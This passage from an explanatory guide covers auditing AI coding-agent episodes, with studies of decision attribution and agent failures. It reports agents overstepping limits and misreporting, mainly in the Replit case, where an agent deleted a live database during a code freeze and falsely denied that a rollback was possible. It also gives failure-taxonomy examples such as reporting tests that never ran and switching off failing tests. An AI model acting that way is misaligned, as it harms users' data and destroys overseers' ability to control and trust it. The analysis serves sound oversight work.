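The episode begins when someone starts writing the assignment, because the mistake may be in the request or the permissions. The end is harder to define. If the analysis of the password-reset page stops at the merge, the episode looks like a success. Following each change for the same period, such as 90 days after release, makes episodes comparable, although some faults can take longer to appear.

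The team should collect the records before logs expire and memories change. No single record is enough. A diff shows changes to files but not a command that altered a database. An action log may show that a test ran, but not that anyone read the result. The team should treat the agent's report as a set of claims and check them against the other records.

The list should include decisions that nobody noticed. For example, the agent let reset links work twice, with no stated authority and no evidence. These entries suggest the remedy. If the agent broke a written rule, the team probably needs an enforced limit. The team needs a better request if the original left the question open, and a better check if a person approved the change on thin evidence. The four parts of a delegation contract can remind the team where to look.

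The team can find the earliest check by going through the episode from the beginning, for instance using the seven stages of supervision. For the reset link, that check was comparing the request with OWASP's published advice before the agent started. The next would have been a test that opened a used link. The team can run that test on the old code to confirm that it fails. The team should also ask how much time the check would take if everyone used it on similar work. Ten minutes on each of 100 tasks comes to nearly 17 hours, which is too much if the check prevents only one fault that takes 8 hours to repair.

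The outcome of a delegated task doesn't by itself show whether delegating it was a good decision. In the earlier illustration of the expected-cost rule, delegating was the better choice when a missed defect wasted only 10 hours, even though 6% of delegated tasks ended in one. Letting an agent change the live password storage without a rehearsal is a bad decision even if nothing breaks. Decisions are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known, because people tend to believe afterwards that it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. One remedy is to show a colleague the assignment, the permissions and the planned checks, and ask them to judge the decision before telling them what happened.

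### Asking for a check and doing one

An analyst can easily credit a person with a check that they only requested. Suppose a developer tells the agent to make sure that each reset link works only once. The prompt proves that the developer asked for this, and the action log may prove that the agent ran a test, but neither proves that the developer opened a used link and saw the "expired" page.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) built a research procedure called Say, Do, Understand around this distinction. It treats a developer's prompts, on-screen activity and later explanations as separate kinds of evidence. The researchers collect all three and prepare them, for example by matching each explanation to the code the developer submitted. They analyse each kind separately, combine the results into a profile of each developer, and only then interpret the patterns.

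Ten experienced developers took part in a trial of the procedure, using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. Each session lasted up to two and a quarter hours, and 136 automated tests measured how much of the added functionality worked. Three language models graded the developers' explanations of the first two tasks, with a maximum score of 14 points.

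Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both test results and understanding. Of the other two, one passed only 31 tests but scored 10 points for understanding. The second passed 112 tests and scored zero for understanding, admitting, "I didn't really look at any files." Nearly 30% of that developer's prompts asked the agent to check its work. The five developers who understood least asked for such checks in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for the other five.

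Ten people are too few to establish a general pattern, and Qiao and colleagues don't claim one. The understanding scores also cover only two tasks, while the tests cover six. But the developer who scored zero shows that someone can deliver largely working code without being able to explain it. A team can apply the idea without recording anyone's screen by noting, for each check in the file, who asked for it, who carried it out and who can explain the result.

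### Who made the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attributes decisions on a much larger scale, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed them as planning (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run), then attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

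On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Long unattended stretches are therefore a good place to look for choices that the user didn't make.

These percentages count every decision equally, so a user who made seven of ten planning decisions may still have left the most important one to Claude. A model reading a transcript can also miss decisions that nobody mentioned. If the conversation never covered whether reset links can be reused, the transcript contains no decision about this to attribute to the user or Claude. An analyst should also read the diff and check what the program now does in each case that the request didn't cover.

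Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but concedes they are hard to validate, partly because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably. The study also leaves out automated runs with no user in the conversation, where agents presumably make more of the decisions.

The success rate in Anthropic's data depends heavily on the standard used. When users seemed to be novices at the task, a model that read the transcripts judged 77% of sessions at least partly successful. Only 15% succeeded fully and contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. For users with at least intermediate expertise, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so even the stricter standard provides little information about faults that appear later.

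An attribution shows who made a decision but not who should have. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks. They began with the writings of four well-known programmers who adopted coding agents early, then surveyed 171 users of coding agents and 69 non-users in August and September 2026. The table gives the average answers for eight of the tasks.

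| Who should do it? (1 = the human alone, 5 = the agent alone) | Agent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Make the final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Decide what a task must achieve | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Judge which information matters for a task | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 3.01 | 2.54 |
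| Split work into pieces that a person can review | 3.21 | 2.35 |
| Write code and check it with tests | 3.72 | 2.41 |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4.17 | 2.92 |

In 2025 the four early adopters had kept five of these jobs for themselves. The agent users in the survey would now share two of them with the agent, namely judging which information matters and splitting up the work. They would still leave setting the goal, defining the evidence and deciding when to ship mainly to people. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, 78% of them wanted to work closely with the agent instead of dividing the work and inspecting the result. About a third wanted this for a familiar task that was easy to check. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

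The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and nearly two-thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the averages don't represent developers in general. They also summarise opinions about who should do the work, not records of who did it. A team that fills in its own answers before an episode can compare them with the log afterwards. If everyone agreed that a person should define the evidence, but the log shows that the agent wrote the acceptance tests and nobody edited them, the team has handed over that decision by accident.

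### Good work that nobody authorised

People can object to an agent's action even when it turns out well. Pochampally, An and Chen call this delegation regret in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026). They had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. None of the tasks involved programming.

In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students gave this task an average of 3.70 for success, but 4.65 for how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. For the other four tasks, the average for wanting the agent to ask first was between 2.40 and 2.85. These included the task the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes, which was finding the right version of an assignment to submit. In that task, the agent only gave advice, so the students could check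 it before acting.

The students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, so some of their regret may reflect doubts about its content. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't establish whether the students cared more that nobody could unsend the email or that an outsider had received it. Still, all 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk.

One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. An analyst would mark that action as authorised and add that the student had given the agent more authority than they wanted to. A team could have a similar problem if its agent repairs the reset link correctly and then releases the repair to every customer. If the assignment allowed releases, the team should narrow the next assignment. If it didn't, the agent exceeded its authority,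 and the team should remove its ability to release. In both cases, a file containing only "link fixed, no complaints" would omit the problem.

### Naming what went wrong

To compare episodes, a team needs consistent names for failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) drew up a list from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. With a language model's help, they identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't want or expect. They sorted the 6,623 failures described in these posts into 23 categories and seven groups. The table paraphrases the group names, and its examples are illustrative.

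| Group | Share of failures (%) | Example from the reset page |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0 | The agent reruns a failing test all night |
| Departing from instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8 | It rewrites the emails despite an instruction to leave them alone |
| Misreporting | 17.3 | It reports a test that it never ran |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7 | It releases the page without asking |
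| Poor conduct in conversation | 6.8 | It agrees with a mistaken correction |
| Exposing information | 2.5 | It copies customers' addresses into a public log |
| Meeting the measure but missing the goal | 1.9 | It switches off the failing test |

The shares reflect what people choose to post about, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. The list concerns how agents behave, and the researchers excluded posts in which an agent couldn't solve a problem. The reusable reset link may not fit any category on the list, because the agent broke no instruction and hid nothing. A team that adopts the list should add categories for ordinary mistakes and for gaps in the request.

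Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The participants then read short scenarios, and at least one of them had experienced each category. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it. For example, 81% of those asked had encountered excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A team that lists its incidents from memory will therefore miss many of them, and reading out the categories at the meeting should help.

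The participants also expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement. If they are right, a team's worst failures may be ones it hasn't noticed.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a service for building and running applications, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the deletion affected data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The press accounts rely heavily on Lemkin's posts on X and his screenshots of the agent's replies.

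The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) notes that Lemkin blogged about using Replit on 12 July. Sources differ on the date of the deletion. In a post of 18 July headed "Day 9", which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, he described the deletion as the end of the previous day. That points to 17 July, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to the 18th. The analysis should start when the agent first got access to the live data, because that access made the deletion possible, and run at least until Lemkin recovered the data.

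The available evidence consists of Lemkin's posts, some of his instructions and some of the agent's replies. He had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent also had a standing instruction to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The table lists the main decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | Authority | Evidence at the time |
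|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent work where it could delete live data | Lemkin, within the options that Replit offered | His own | Several days of use, with mixed results |
| Run the command that deleted the database | The agent | None, since both the freeze and the standing instruction forbade it | Unknown |
| Tell Lemkin that a rollback was impossible | The agent | Not needed to answer a question | Apparently none, since Replit's guide described a rollback |
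| Try the rollback anyway | Lemkin | His own | Unknown |

The agent's statement in the screenshots that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model can produce an explanation for almost anything when asked, and it bases the explanation on the conversation so far. Lemkin's question, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, had already accused the agent of deleting everything without permission. The action log would be better evidence of what happened, though it might not explain why.

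The episode fits several of Mittal and colleagues' groups because the agent broke an instruction, took a drastic step without asking and misreported what was possible. The AI Incident Database also contains reports of fabricated test results and fake data.

Lemkin could have caught the error before the deletion. Before the application held any real records, he could have declared a freeze on a copy with invented data and asked the agent for a change. If the change had gone through, he would have known that the freeze was only an instruction. Ordinary use seems to have produced the same result without a test, because he complained in his post of 18 July that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". He could therefore have discovered that the live data was unprotected no later than the first time the agent ignored a freeze.

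A separate check would have exposed the agent's false advice about recovery. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed changes to the database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. The engineer Jack Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin later tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

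Judged by its outcome, the episode was a disaster until the rollback worked and a bad scare afterwards, but the decision to give the agent access was equally good or bad either way. Using an agent to build a prototype was reasonable, since a bad page is easy to throw away, but Lemkin should not have left live records within its reach once he had seen how it behaved. Tom's Hardware reports that he had complained of "rogue changes" and made-up data before the deletion, though he was still positive about the product on the evening of Day 8. The timing matters because he wrote his remark about ignored freezes after the deletion, when hindsight could have made earlier lapses seem worse.

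Replit shares the responsibility because its product carried out a destructive command during a freeze and its agent gave wrong advice about recovery. Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit later began separating databases, which suggests that customers previously had no simple way to give the agent a test copy. Lemkin could still have kept the real records elsewhere.

The public record leaves out several facts that could change this judgement. Lemkin may not have realised the agent could alter the live database. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of the text the model received before it acted, in which case the fault lies more with Replit's harness than with the model. It is also unclear whether the rollback restored every record, and when the freeze began, since Lemkin and the agent had rewritten important pages earlier that day.

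### What a hundred episodes show

One episode can show that a check was missing, but a team has to count across many episodes to learn how often its checks fail. The table shows 100 illustrative episodes as they would look to someone who knew which changes were defective.

| Changes (illustrative) | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Defective | 6 | 14 | 20 |
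| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The team catches 14 of the 20 defective changes, a catch rate of 70%, and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound ones (5%). Of the 82 changes it accepts, 6 are defective (7.3%). A team could replace the guesses in the expected-cost rule with counts like these.

The 7.3% depends on the agent as well as the check. If only 5 of the 100 changes had been defective, the same check would have left about 1.6% of the accepted work defective.

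The acceptance rate, which is 82% here, is a very poor measure of quality, although managers often look at it because it is easy to collect. A reviewer who rejected 18 of 100 changes at random would also accept 82, and about 16 of those would be defective. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it rises to about 88%, the agent may have improved and now get 90 changes in 100 right, in which case about 3% of accepted work is defective. Or reviewers may be tired and now catch only 40% of the defective changes, in which case nearly 14% of accepted work is defective.

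A real team can't fill in the table directly, because it learns about accepted defects only when they cause problems. Suppose the team has found 2 of the 6. It then knows of 16 defective changes, 14 of which it caught, and calculates a catch rate of 88% instead of the true 70%. It also believes that 2.4% of its accepted changes are defective, when the true figure is 7.3%. If it assumes that every rejected change was defective, the apparent catch rate rises to 90%, because the 4 sound changes it rejected now count as caught defects.

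Because of this bias, better monitoring can make a team look worse. If it reveals the other 4 defects, the measured catch rate falls from 88% to 70%, even though the reviewers' work hasn't changed. Recent changes also look better than old ones because their faults have had less time to appear. A fair comparison requires tracking every change for the same number of days.

Hindsight can distort the counts in the opposite direction. Suppose that after an outage, analysts find that an accepted change handled dates in a way that nobody had forbidden and that had seemed sensible at the time. They find three more accepted changes that do the same and count all four as defective, which raises the number of accepted defects from 6 to 10 and lowers the apparent catch rate from 70% to 58%. To prevent this, the team should define "defective" before counting, for example as breaking a requirement or named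 standard that applied when the change was accepted. It can record the date problem separately, as a gap in the requirements.

Studying only the failures can also mislead a team about their cause. Suppose reviewers spent less than five minutes on 5 of the 6 defective changes they accepted (83%) and on 61 of the 76 sound changes (80%). Short reviews were almost as common among the sound changes, so they do little to explain the defects. A team that looked only at the defective changes might order longer reviews that make no difference.

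The best correction is to re-review a random sample of all accepted changes, as suggested earlier for changes merged without human review. If the team re-reviews 41 of the 82 and finds 3 defective, doubling that gives an estimate of 6, which happens to be right. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13, or higher if the second reviewers also miss defects. Re-reviewing a sample of the rejected changes would similarly show how much good work the team throws away.
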